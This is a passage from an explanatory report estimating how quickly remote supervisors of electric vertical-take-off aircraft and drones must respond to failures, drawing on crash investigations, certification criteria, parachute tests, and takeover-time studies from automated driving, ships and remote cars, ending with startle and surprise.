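| 10 m | 1.4 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 30 m | 2.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 100 m | 4.5 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

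Drag does little to slow an aircraft in a short fall. If an aircraft's drag would equal its weight at 40 metres per second, its drag at 10 metres per second is only about 6% of its weight.

An aircraft can tip over even faster. When one rotor stops, the rotors on the opposite side keep producing thrust and roll the aircraft towards the failed rotor. With a constant rolling acceleration α, the aircraft turns through an angle of ½αt² in time t. An acceleration of 10 radians per second squared tips it by 60 degrees, or 1.05 radians, in 0.46 seconds. At that angle, only half of the remaining thrust points upwards, and less than half of a person's one-second reaction time has passed.

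Larger aircraft tip more slowly. For aircraft of the same shape and density, rolling acceleration is inversely proportional to size, so one four times as large would take about 0.9 seconds to tip. Air resistance also slows the roll, and software that quickly reduces thrust on the opposite side can stop it.

### Losing one rotor

Redundant rotors limit how fast an aircraft falls after a rotor failure more than they limit how fast it rolls. If one of eight equally loaded rotors stops, the aircraft loses an eighth of its lift and drops only about 15 cm in the next half second, but by then it may already have tipped too far to recover.

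Two papers on tilt-rotor drones, *VTOL Failure Detection and Recovery by Utilizing Redundancy* (2022) and *Design, Modeling and Control for a Tilt-rotor VTOL UAV* (2022), describe what happened when one motor shut down in hover. If the flight software had no information about the failure, it kept sending commands to the dead motor, and the aircraft immediately went into a violent turn, lost control and crashed. When the software had that information, it shifted the work to the remaining motors.

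A four-rotor drone that loses one rotor cannot hold its heading, but it can stay up if the software lets it spin. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) tested an onboard controller in simulated flights that started from random positions and rotations. In over 95% of them, the controller recovered the drone with a height loss of less than 10 m, a distance that takes 1.4 seconds in free fall.

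### Losing several rotors

One broken part can disable several motors, as a test flight in England showed. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2024), investigated the 9 August 2023 crash of a prototype VX4, an eVTOL made by Vertical Aerospace. The aircraft weighed up to 3.7 tonnes and had eight electric motors. It was hovering at 30 feet (9 m) with nobody on board, and the remote pilot had switched off motor 1 to test how the aircraft flew without it.

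As the aircraft began to move forwards, a propeller blade came off motor 3. The unbalanced propeller broke the structure that held the motor, and the broken section tore through wiring in the wing. Motor 1 restarted automatically, but the flight computers lost the tilt position of motor 4 and, as designed, commanded it to stop. They also lost contact with motor 7. The aircraft stayed roughly level but hit the ground three seconds after the blade came off.

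The aircraft landed at 19.45 feet (5.9 m) per second, nearly twice the speed its landing gear could absorb. If it accelerated steadily to that speed from 30 feet, the remaining rotors would have carried about 80% of its weight and the fall would have taken 3.1 seconds, which agrees well with the recorded time.

The conditions for human intervention were unusually good. The remote pilot was flying a single aircraft, a second pilot was watching it directly, and a team of engineers was following the telemetry. But the recorded data contained no sign of trouble before the blade came off. A pilot who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have had another 1.5 seconds to restore lift, with damaged wiring and two motors not working.

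When some rotors lose only part of their thrust, the others may be able to make up for it. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) simulated a drone in transition that lost half the thrust of three rotors and a fifth of its control surfaces' effectiveness. The onboard controller compensated by increasing power to the other rotors.

### Battery and power-bus failures

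A power bus distributes electricity from the batteries to several motors. If it fails suddenly, all the motors it supplies stop together, unless they have a second supply. The number of independent buses can therefore matter more than the number of rotors.

Suppose an aircraft has eight rotors and needs 60% of their maximum thrust to hover. If two power buses feed four rotors each, losing one bus leaves at most 50% of the maximum thrust, enough to support 83% of the weight. The aircraft then falls from 30 m to the ground in about 6 seconds, if the remaining rotors are placed so that it stays level. If four buses feed two rotors each, losing one leaves 75%, and the aircraft can keep hovering.

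Designers can also give each motor two power supplies, as Joby Aviation did in its JAS4-2 prototype, which had six motors and four battery packs. The FAA requires the energy system's components to be independent enough that the failure of one does not cause an unacceptable loss of energy.

### Flight-control and sensor faults

A flight computer with wrong information can lose control of a healthy aircraft. In the VX4 crash, the computers overestimated the failing motor's speed for the first second. To keep the aircraft balanced, they slowed two other motors, which reduced lift when the aircraft most needed it.

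The time available depends on which measurement is wrong. A false roll rate reading can make the software tip the aircraft in about half a second. A small error in the estimated angle leaves more time. If the software estimates that the aircraft is level when it is tilted by 10 degrees, the aircraft accelerates sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared. It drifts 8 metres in 3 seconds and 22 metres in 5 seconds, so the supervisor's time depends on the distance to the nearest building.

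Stuck control surfaces often leave more time in cruise. In *Design, Modeling and Control for a Tilt-rotor VTOL UAV*, the drone's elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose, locked, and the software kept the height within about 4 m by using the tilting motors instead.

### Vortex ring state

A rotor can also lose lift without any part failing. If an aircraft descends steeply at low forward speed, its rotors may sink into the air they have just pushed down. In this condition, called a vortex ring state, air circulates in a ring around the edge of each rotor instead of flowing cleanly through it. Adding power may make it worse. The usual recovery is to move forwards or sideways into undisturbed air.

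The danger from a vortex ring is greatest when the aircraft descends at close to the speed of its rotors' downwash. In a hover, a 10 kg drone whose rotors sweep a total of 1 square metre produces a downwash of about 6 metres per second at the rotors. If it loses a fifth of its lift at 30 m while descending at 5 metres per second, it reaches the ground in about 3.5 seconds. These figures are invented, and the loss of lift in a real vortex ring fluctuates. Designers can avoid most of the problem by limiting how fast the aircraft may descend vertically.

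### The Joby crash

Height does not help if the aircraft breaks up. Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary DCA22FA082* reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the loss of a Joby JAS4-2 near Jolon, California, on 16 February 2022. A remote pilot was flying the aircraft, with nobody on board, in a test that deliberately exceeded its expected operating conditions, so the crash cannot show how often such failures would occur in normal service.

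The aircraft was diving at about 8,900 feet (2,700 m) and had reached 181 knots. At that speed, the propeller on the inner right wing began to resonate, meaning the airflow kept adding energy to one of its natural vibrations. Some blades twisted to a steeper angle than the computer had commanded, and one broke off near its root.

The loose blade struck the propeller on the outer right wing. That propeller lost a blade, and its motor unit came off the aircraft. Three more blades left the first propeller within a couple of seconds. The right tail propeller then lost a blade and its motor unit separated, followed by others. The aircraft rolled rapidly to the left, went into an inverted dive and hit the ground about half a nautical mile from where the failure began. Nobody was injured.

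A fall from 2,700 m takes more than 20 seconds, even without air resistance. The remote pilot had far less time to save the aircraft, because the pilot lost control as the motors came off. In the video, the propeller looked normal seconds before the first blade broke away, and the abnormal blade angle was visible only about 0.07 seconds before.

The tilt mechanism on the inner right wing had shown warning signs on previous flights, moving more and carrying higher loads than its counterpart on the left. Scerri (2024) notes in *Lessons learned from Joby's 2022 eVTOL accident* that only about 90 seconds passed between the previous high-speed test and the start of the dive, and asks whether that was enough time to review the data. A person could still have cancelled the dive during that interval. Joby told Scerri that it had since made design changes and added instrumentation and testing to rule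 out a repeat.

### What European and US criteria require after a failure

EASA divides eVTOL aircraft into two categories, Enhanced and Basic. According to the aviation magazine *Vertical*, Category Enhanced covers aircraft that may carry paying passengers over congested areas. After a critical failure, these aircraft must be able to continue flying and land safely. A Category Basic aircraft must at least be able to make a controlled emergency landing, according to EASA's *Fourth Publication of Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2025).

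For a Category Enhanced take-off, the manufacturer sets a decision point. The aircraft must be able to return to the take-off area and stop if a critical failure occurs before that point, and to continue the take-off if one occurs after it. Once at its safety speed, it must climb at least 4.5 m per 100 m forwards until it is 200 feet (61 m) above either the take-off surface or the top of its vertical climb, and at least 2.5 m per 100 m after that. EASA's standard vertical take-off volume puts the top of the vertical climb at 100 feet (30.5 m). A free fall from that height would take 2.5 seconds.

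When manufacturers calculate whether the pilot can act in time, they must allow at least 0.5 seconds for the pilot to notice the failure and 1 second to make an input. An aircraft in free fall drops 11 m in those 1.5 seconds and reaches almost 15 m/s. EASA notes that the pilot may need longer, depending on the aircraft, the cockpit and the physical cues. A remote pilot feels none of the motion, and the 1.5 seconds include no delay for a radio link. Pilots in NASA's traffic simulations took 4 to 5 seconds to touch the controls after a red warning.

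The FAA also offers two levels. After a critical loss of thrust, an "increased performance" aircraft must be able to climb to a safe height and fly on to an airport. An "essential performance" aircraft needs only to remain controllable, and may have to land wherever it can. It must be able to abandon a take-off safely at any point up to 50 feet (15 m) and land safely from any point on its approach. If it cannot maintain height during the transition, the manufacturer must determine how much height it will lose.

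Aircraft at both levels must also be capable of a controlled emergency landing, by gliding, autorotation or an equivalent means, after a more serious loss of thrust that prevents continued flight. The pilot must be able to choose the direction and area of touchdown. The FAA also requires that a likely powerplant failure not force the crew to act immediately to keep the remaining motors running, so onboard systems have to handle the first seconds.

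Cascading failures need a separate analysis, since a broken blade can destroy the redundancy that the other rotors provide. Under EASA's method for Category Enhanced, as Scerri describes it, the first failure must not be catastrophic, and the manufacturer then calculates how likely it is to cause a second. If the combined probability is below one in a billion per flight hour, the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the second failure must not be catastrophic either, and the manufacturer moves on to a third. *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025), from the European standards organisation EUROCAE, covers single causes that disable several lift systems at once.

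### How high a parachute needs to be

A whole-aircraft parachute can help when the aircraft can neither hover nor glide. A rocket or another explosive charge pulls the parachute out, but the canopy needs time to fill with air. The minimum height for it to work depends on the parachute, the aircraft's speed and angle, and any delay before someone or something triggers it.

Littell's NASA report, *Challenges in Vehicle Safety and Occupant Protection*, gives 400 feet (122 m) as the lowest height at which the parachute on a Cirrus light aeroplane had been used successfully in level flight. In the air-taxi flights Uber was then planning, the vertical climb and the start of the transition took place at or below 300 feet (91 m). Littell still argued that all such aircraft should carry parachutes, with designs better suited to low heights.

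Later parachute systems have worked at lower heights. New Atlas' *Ballistic multi-parachute system saves eVTOL in low-altitude fall* describes a 2023 test from 50 m by the Chinese company AeroHT. The parachutes began to catch air after about 1.5 seconds and opened fully after about 3, and the aircraft landed at 5.2 metres per second. A free fall from the same height takes 3.2 seconds. The evidence is a company video that omits the moment of impact, so it shows that a deployment from 50 m is possible but not how reliable it would be. Plane & Pilot's *BlackFly In Ballistic Chute Test* reports a deployment from a 400-foot hover, one of seven successful tests of that aircraft's parachute.

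*A Novel Zero-Zero Safety System for VTOL Aircraft* (2018) put the minimum working height of the parachutes of its time at about 100 to 150 feet (30 to 46 m). Together, these figures suggest that the minimum may be between 30 and 120 m, depending on the design, and that the lowest part of a vertical take-off remains unprotected.

The minimum height is considerably greater if a person has to trigger the parachute. An aircraft in free fall drops about 100 m in the 4.5 seconds that a remote pilot might need to touch the controls. At 50 m, a parachute that takes 3 seconds to open has to fire almost as soon as the failure occurs.

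Some manufacturers oppose parachutes for city flights. One told AIN (2022), an aviation news outlet, that nobody can steer the aircraft once the parachute is out, and that prearranged emergency landing sites along the route are better. The loss of steering also makes it difficult to meet the FAA's criteria, which require the pilot to be able to choose where to touch down.

### Failures that leave minutes

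Other power problems develop slowly enough for a supervisor to help. In the Joby test flight, the battery had fallen to about half its charge after less than 15 minutes in the air. A battery that drains faster than planned can therefore leave several minutes to choose a landing site, if someone notices in time. The FAA requires the aircraft to show its crew how much usable energy remains.

The usable time depends on how the aircraft will land. Suppose a drone has 20% of its charge left and uses 2% a minute in cruise but 6% a minute in a hover. It can cruise for 10 minutes or hover for just over 3. If it must hover for 1 minute to land, it can cruise for only 7 minutes first. A supervisor who spends 2 minutes finding out what is wrong has 5 minutes of cruise left to reach a landing site.

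Gradual overheating can leave a similar amount of time. If a motor is 20 degrees below its limit and warming by 4 degrees a minute, the supervisor has 5 minutes to reduce power or divert. But if the aircraft is still hovering when the motor reaches its limit and shuts down, the remaining rotors have to rebalance it within a fraction of a second.

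## Takeover times in automated driving and how far they apply to aircraft

The pilots in NASA's simulations were watching the right aircraft and expected trouble. Most of the evidence on people who were busy with something else comes from automated cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself while the driver reads, types or watches a film, but the driver has to take over when the car reaches its limits. Researchers have tested this takeover with thousands of drivers, mostly in simulators.

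### What takeover time measures

Takeover time is usually defined as the time from the start of a takeover request until the start of manual driving. This definition comes from ISO 21959, a document of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as reported in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). Some researchers take manual driving to start when the driver is physically ready, for example when their hands return to the wheel, while others wait for the first deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues prefer the later moment, which studies usually register when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%.

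The process continues after both moments. Suppose a driver is reading on a phone when the car sounds a tone. The driver looks up after half a second, has their eyes on the road after 1 second and their hands on the wheel after 2, and brakes after 2.7, so the takeover time is 2.7 seconds. But the driver may not notice a motorcycle in the next lane until 6 seconds after the tone, and the car may take 12 seconds to settle at a steady speed in its lane. These figures are invented, but researchers measure each of these intervals, and confusing one with another can cause an error of several seconds.

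ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) offers shared concepts and sets no requirements. It models the change from automated to manual driving as a process that ends when the vehicle is fully stabilised. It also covers cases in which the car makes no takeover request and the driver has to notice that the automation is failing, for example because it is following the wrong lane markings. With no alert to measure from, researchers measure takeover time from the event itself.

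### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, each for a different group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The shortest and longest takeover times came from very different tasks. In one of the fastest experiments, participants only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds, since they had no reason to hurry.

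To find out what makes people faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby instead of none* | +0.49 seconds |
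| Visual task with both hands free instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 seconds |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert* | −1.41 seconds |

*Five or fewer experiments.

They also built a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. For a driver who is busy with a visual task and hears an alert 8 seconds or less before a collision, the model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. This rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device, and to 3.43 seconds if the situation is not urgent. The model predicts 1.62 seconds for a driver whose job is to watch the road while the car drives. This driver is on the loop, in the terms used for supervisors, and takes over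 about half a second faster than the driver busy with a visual task.

Age made no consistent difference to takeover times, although simple reactions slow as people get older. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times largely reflect how soon people choose to act, and that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously.

Later reviews mostly refine these results. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024) combined 42 papers and classified tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. It reports that tasks that occupy the eyes and mind lengthen takeover time, and tasks that also occupy the hands lengthen it more. A supervisor who is typing a new route for one drone when another raises an alert is using their eyes, mind and hands.

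Takeover times measured in real cars are shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, less than half the mean that Zhang and colleagues found. The averages for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers and situations probably differed too, so the gap does not measure the effect of simulators alone. Zhang and colleagues caution that people may feel less at risk in a simulator and respond more slowly. They expect simulators to show more reliably whether a factor speeds people up or slows them down than exactly how long a takeover takes.

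### More time and slower responses

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers who had 5, 8 and 10 seconds before the car reached its limit took an average of 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds to respond. With time to spare, drivers check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before they act. The trade publication EE World reports that the driver-behaviour researchers Eriksson and Stanton found takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations.

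An average takeover time is therefore not the minimum a person needs. NASA's pilots likewise waited longer after a caution than after a red warning. A fast response also doesn't prove that the person had enough time. In some of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking hard or steering abruptly.

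The design of the experiments explains part of the pattern. If a car will hit an obstacle in 5 seconds, the driver cannot record a takeover time longer than that. Drivers who never react have no takeover time, so they are left out of the average. If nine of ten drivers respond after 3 seconds and the tenth never responds and crashes, the experiment reports a mean of 3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions make the published means too low.

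Very early requests also have a drawback, because drivers who see nothing wrong may take them for false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that results first improve as drivers get more time and then slowly worsen, although nobody has yet measured the full curve.

#### Averages and slow responders

Zhang and colleagues found that individual takeover times tend to vary more when the mean is longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. A condition that slows the typical driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers by much more.

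In one example from the tables of Liang and colleagues, drivers who were watching a video and received an urgent visual and vibrating alert took 1.88 seconds on average to take over (standard deviation 0.80). In another, older drivers who were reading and had plenty of time took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84). If takeover times in both groups are lognormally distributed, the slowest 1% take more than 4.5 seconds in the first group and more than 10.3 in the second. The means therefore differ by about 2.5 seconds, but the cut-offs for the slowest 1% differ by almost 6.

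Adding a fixed margin to the average therefore protects people well in easy conditions but badly in hard ones. Even the standard deviation gives little information about the rarest failures, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or set a general standard for how much time is safe.

### Rebuilding a picture of the traffic

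Touching the controls takes much less time than finding out what is going on. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the scene. They made smaller errors after longer videos. In a later paper, Lu, Happee and de Winter estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

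*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* reports a similar figure for hazards that had not yet appeared. Drivers took over from the automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a place where a danger might emerge, such as a parked lorry that could be hiding a pedestrian. The researchers tracked the drivers' eyes to see whether they anticipated the danger. Drivers who had driven by hand throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who took over 4 seconds before the hazard location. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds after taking over to anticipate hazards as well as those who had driven by hand throughout.

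Many drivers therefore steer or brake several seconds before they understand the traffic around them. This often works in a car, because braking is a reasonable first response to most dangers ahead. It works less well when the right action depends on something the driver has not yet seen, such as a vehicle in the lane they are about to enter.

The gap also affects how much time a car should give its driver. Researchers have commonly tested 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have poor situation awareness with that much time. The experiments in their review recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the traffic and what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues calculated that drivers make their first input an average of 6 seconds before the recommended time runs out. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, less than a third of the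 recommended time.

A good takeover also requires mental capacity. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 drivers each took over nine times, 7 seconds before they would have hit a crash scene on a motorway. The amount of traffic varied, as did the difficulty of the memory tasks the drivers did beforehand. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but takeover quality depended more on "spare capacity", the difference between what drivers could handle and what the situation required. An overloaded supervisor might likewise answer an alert promptly but choose the wrong landing site.

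### The case for applying driving results to aircraft

Drivers of automated cars and remote supervisors are in a similar position. Automation controls a moving vehicle, the person's attention has drifted or gone elsewhere, and an alert calls them back to a situation they did not see develop. Driving results could therefore stand in for aircraft data if five assumptions hold:

- the person has a similar task after the alert;
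- drivers and supervisors have similar abilities;
- the controls are within reach;
- the alerts are comparable;
- the vehicle can stay safe for a while if nobody responds.

#### The task

In a typical driving experiment, the car approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane, and the driver, who can see it through the windscreen, has to brake or change lanes. A remote aircraft supervisor may have to interpret a battery reading, compare landing sites, think about height as well as direction, and talk to a controller. The takeover times measured in drivers are likely to be shorter than a supervisor would need for these decisions.

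Some aircraft emergencies are less complicated, however, and a supervisor who only has to approve a prepared manoeuvre may have an easier task than a driver in heavy traffic. The data do not support correcting the driving figures for difficulty. Across the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took 3.43 seconds on average when they only had to keep the car steady on a straight road, and 2.66 seconds when they had to choose between braking and steering. The harder choices came in more urgent situations, so urgency may have hidden the effect of difficulty.

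#### The people

The limits of human eyes, ears and nervous systems will apply to both drivers and supervisors. But supervisors may have advantages, because an employer can select and train them, forbid them to hold a phone, and make them practise particular emergencies. Most participants in driving experiments are ordinary motorists, and many are students.

Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, which suggests that training can help. But those drivers repeated the task within the same experiment, whereas a supervisor may go months between real emergencies. In 92 of the 129 experiments, participants drove in more than one condition, so recent practice shortens many of the published averages. A supervisor who meets a failure for the first time may be slower than these averages, even after good training.

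Experience in a related job may not help either. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) compared ship navigators with video gamers in a simulated remote control centre. Both groups had useful skills, but neither did better than the other. This is relevant to the proposed US rules, which would not require flight coordinators to hold a pilot certificate. The experiment compared people's backgrounds and did not test a training programme, so it does not show that training is useless.

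#### The controls

Zhang and colleagues cite research in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the alert, even though their steering wheel and pedals are always in the same place and always control the same car. This movement time helps explain why a handheld device causes such a long delay.

A supervisor at a desk may avoid most of this movement by already having a hand on the mouse. But the mouse may be controlling the wrong aircraft, and the right command may be two menus away. Drivers in highly urgent situations took 2.25 seconds on average to make their first input, and NASA's pilots took longer than that just to enter a command after a red warning. An estimate for aircraft therefore can't simply add the extra 1.33 seconds for a handheld device, or leave it out without allowing for the time needed to select the aircraft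 and enter the command.

A single button that put the aircraft into a safe holding manoeuvre would make a remote supervisor's situation more like that of a driver taking over from an automated car. Takeover times from driving might then indicate how soon a supervisor would press the button, but not how soon they would know what to do next.

#### The alerts

A remote supervisor would be slower to take over than a driver. A takeover request in a car has one meaning, and the driver can look up and see the road. In a control room, a tone may concern any of several aircraft and may not need an immediate response. The supervisor also cannot feel the vehicle brake or sway, as a driver can.

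On the other hand, aircraft alerts can come much earlier. A caution about other traffic may appear 60 to 75 seconds before the loss of well clear, while many driving experiments give people less than 10 seconds in total. A supervisor with a minute has time to finish a sentence, find the right aircraft and study the map. This advantage disappears if a short-range sensor detects the traffic late or a motor fails in a hover. People also tend to respond more slowly when they have a longer warning, so not all of the extra time will be left for the manoeuvre.

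Remote aircraft supervisors should also respond faster to alerts that use sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, because people can hear a tone or feel a vibration while they look elsewhere. How much time this would save is uncertain, because the estimate comes from five or fewer driving experiments, and none of those drivers had to work out which vehicle the alert concerned.

#### A safe fallback

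An automated car can often slow down while it waits for its driver, and stopping usually reduces the energy of a crash even if it blocks the road. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. A multirotor can hover, which uses more power than cruising on wings, but only if its motors, battery and position measurements still work. Hovering may therefore be unavailable in the emergencies that most need a fallback.

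In cruise, however, an aircraft has more room for error than a car. A car travelling at 100 km/h with 0.85 metres between it and the lane line on each side crosses the line 1.8 seconds after veering off course by 1 degree. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second with the same error takes almost two minutes to drift 100 metres, which may do no harm in open airspace. The aircraft loses most of this advantage near the ground or between buildings.

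The assumption of a safe fallback therefore holds better for a working drone that needs a new route than for one that has lost lift. Driving results may even exaggerate the danger of a slow supervisor when the drone only needs rerouting. But a drone in free fall from 30 metres hits the ground in 2.5 seconds, and even a supervisor who matched the 2.25-second average of drivers in highly urgent situations would use most of that time to take over.

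### Evidence from remote ships and cars

Remote supervision of ships and cars is closer to the work of an aircraft supervisor, because the person is away from the vehicle and depends on screens. Far fewer experiments have tested it, but the takeover times are mostly longer than those of drivers inside a car.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments with highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers took more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A drone flying at 100 knots covers about a kilometre in that time. Ships respond slowly and their operators rarely have to act within a few seconds, so some of the difference from takeover times in cars probably reflects how much time the operators thought they had.

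Veitch and colleagues tested the available time directly by giving 32 participants either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Participants also supervised either one or three ships, worked with or without decision support, and monitored passively for either 5 or 30 minutes beforehand. First the automation detected a problem and handed over control, and later participants had to notice a problem themselves and take over. They did worse with 20 seconds, with three ships and without decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored but affected their performance only slightly. That is encouraging, although 30 minutes is much shorter than a normal shift.

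Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 ship's captains how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation when a junior officer calls them. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

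These figures include the walk to the bridge and come from the captains' memories. The captains also served on ships with crews, so their answers are weak evidence of how quickly someone already seated at a remote console could respond. They are more relevant to an on-call specialist who has to leave another room or task to take over an aircraft in trouble. The captains recalled having an average of 8.1 minutes to act in their most stressful emergencies, far more than most aircraft failures would allow.

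The survey also suggests that a good briefing speeds up understanding. Of the 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the handover by the officer on watch as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's automatic messages and alarms. An aircraft supervisor who takes over from automation has no colleague at the scene to explain the problem.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance, from remote assistance, in which the person suggests a path and the car follows it and avoids obstacles. It cites research by Cummings and colleagues, who considered it unsafe to require a remote driver to take over a fast-moving car within seconds. This leaves only situations in which the car is travelling at less than 10 miles (16 km) per hour or has already pulled over.

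Colley and colleagues tested remote assistance in their own experiment. Twenty-three people guided one to four simulated cars through roadworks and had 120 seconds to resolve all the requests. Each car started at about 120 km/h with 200 metres of path already assigned, enough for about 6 seconds of travel. If the operator took too long, the car held up the traffic behind it. The operators could handle several requests, but less well than one. The simulation left out radio link delay, so real operations would be harder.

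Remote assistance resembles the work of a supervisor who tells a drone to hold, divert or land. Its success depends on automation that keeps the vehicle safe until the human responds. Christensen and colleagues built a similar safeguard for boats, in which an AI model that interprets images chooses a cautious manoeuvre, or holds the boat in place, until a remote operator takes control. The faster models needed less than 10 seconds to choose. That is useful if the operator needs 20 seconds or more, but an aircraft that lost lift in a hover would hit the ground before the model had chosen.

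Mutzenich (2022) studied how long remote operators of cars need to understand an unfamiliar scene, a question that applies directly to aircraft. The paper expects remote operators to have poorer situation awareness than people inside the vehicle. The 7 to 8 seconds that drivers need are therefore more likely to be too short than too long for a supervisor who faces an equally complicated situation.

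### What carries over to aircraft

Very few of the driving figures apply to aircraft unchanged. The most likely to do so is the lower limit for a simple, expected response. If people take about 0.9 seconds to brake at a conspicuous stop sign, a supervisor is unlikely to press a single button much faster, however well trained. EASA's 1.5-second minimum for pilots is therefore plausible for a prepared person, but probably too short for someone who was doing something else.

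The time drivers need to rebuild a picture of the traffic can serve as a rough check on estimates for supervisors. A supervisor who was working on another aircraft has to find the right display and then understand it. If understanding alone takes 7 or 8 seconds, a reasonable guess is that the supervisor needs 10 seconds more than NASA's attentive pilots, and this may be too low. The comparison is uncertain because a supervisor looks at symbols, gauges and perhaps a camera picture rather than a road.

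For most of the other findings, only the direction of the effect carries over to aircraft, not its size. Supervisors will probably respond faster to urgent alerts, to sounds and vibrations, and to emergencies they have recently practised, and more slowly if another task occupies their eyes and hands. Conditions that raise the average response time will probably also make the slowest supervisors even slower. NASA's data fit this, since the simulations with long average response times also produced very slow individual responses, but tests with aircraft are needed to establish the exact relationship between mean and spread.

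The overall mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds from driving studies does not apply to aircraft supervisors. It combines urgent and non-urgent situations, depends on how much time the experimenters gave drivers, and usually measures the time until the driver moves the wheel or a pedal. The 7-second allowance common in driving research depends on road speeds and on what a car can do in 7 seconds, so it has no special meaning for a drone. The driving averages also cannot be used to estimate how often a supervisor would fail to respond, because they exclude drivers who never responded.

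## Startle, surprise and delayed reactions

The pilots and drivers in most takeover experiments knew roughly what was coming. In an unexpected emergency, people also have to replace their idea of what is happening, which takes extra time.

### Two different reactions

Startle is a fast bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a gunshot. *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) reports that the first measurable signs appear 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus. The person blinks, tenses their face and neck, and stops what they were doing. They then look for the source of the stimulus. If it turns out to be harmless, the reaction fades, but if it looks dangerous, stress hormones keep the heart rate and breathing up.

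Surprise is a slower mental and emotional reaction to something that does not fit the person's expectations. It requires neither noise nor danger. An autopilot that begins an unexplained climb may surprise a crew without startling them. A lightning strike can startle pilots even when they are flying through a thunderstorm and half expect it.

Surprise usually delays a response longer than startle does, because a surprised person has to work out what is happening before choosing a response, whereas a startled person may already know what to do. Martin, Murray and Bates, in *Startle, Freeze and Denial*, cite experiments in which a strong startle impaired thinking and dexterity for up to 30 seconds. But a surprised person may look for an explanation for much longer. Landman describes a Boeing 737 crew near Brisbane in 2013 who had just dealt with an unwanted climb caused by an autopilot mode.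 When the aircraft later began to bank left, they blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was switched off.

### How surprise delays a response

Landman calls a person's working explanation of a situation a "frame", which includes what is happening, what should happen next and what to do about it. Suppose a supervisor expects a drone to descend to a delivery point in about a minute, but it starts to sink early because its motors are losing thrust. The supervisor may not notice the problem at first, because a descent fits the frame and people easily miss small discrepancies they consider unlikely.

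Once the mismatch is large enough, it interrupts what the supervisor was doing and draws their attention to the odd reading. If they also feel stressed, their attention narrows to whatever is most conspicuous or threatening, and they find it harder to switch between tasks, ignore irrelevant information and see how separate facts fit together.

The supervisor then looks for an explanation. The easiest is that the reading is wrong, which leaves the frame unchanged. They might instead add a detail to the frame, for example that the drone has started its descent early because of the wind. The hardest option is to drop the frame and accept that the descent is unintended. Landman calls this "reframing" and notes that people tend to avoid it.

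If the supervisor finds the right frame, the facts make sense and the response may be obvious. If not, they may keep the old explanation or adopt another wrong one, and then misread new information to fit it. This seems to have happened on West Caribbean Airways Flight 708 in 2005. The aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the captain apparently thought the engines had failed and raised it. The captain disregarded the stall warnings and two calls from the first officer, who had identified the stall.

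### Expected and unexpected emergencies in simulators

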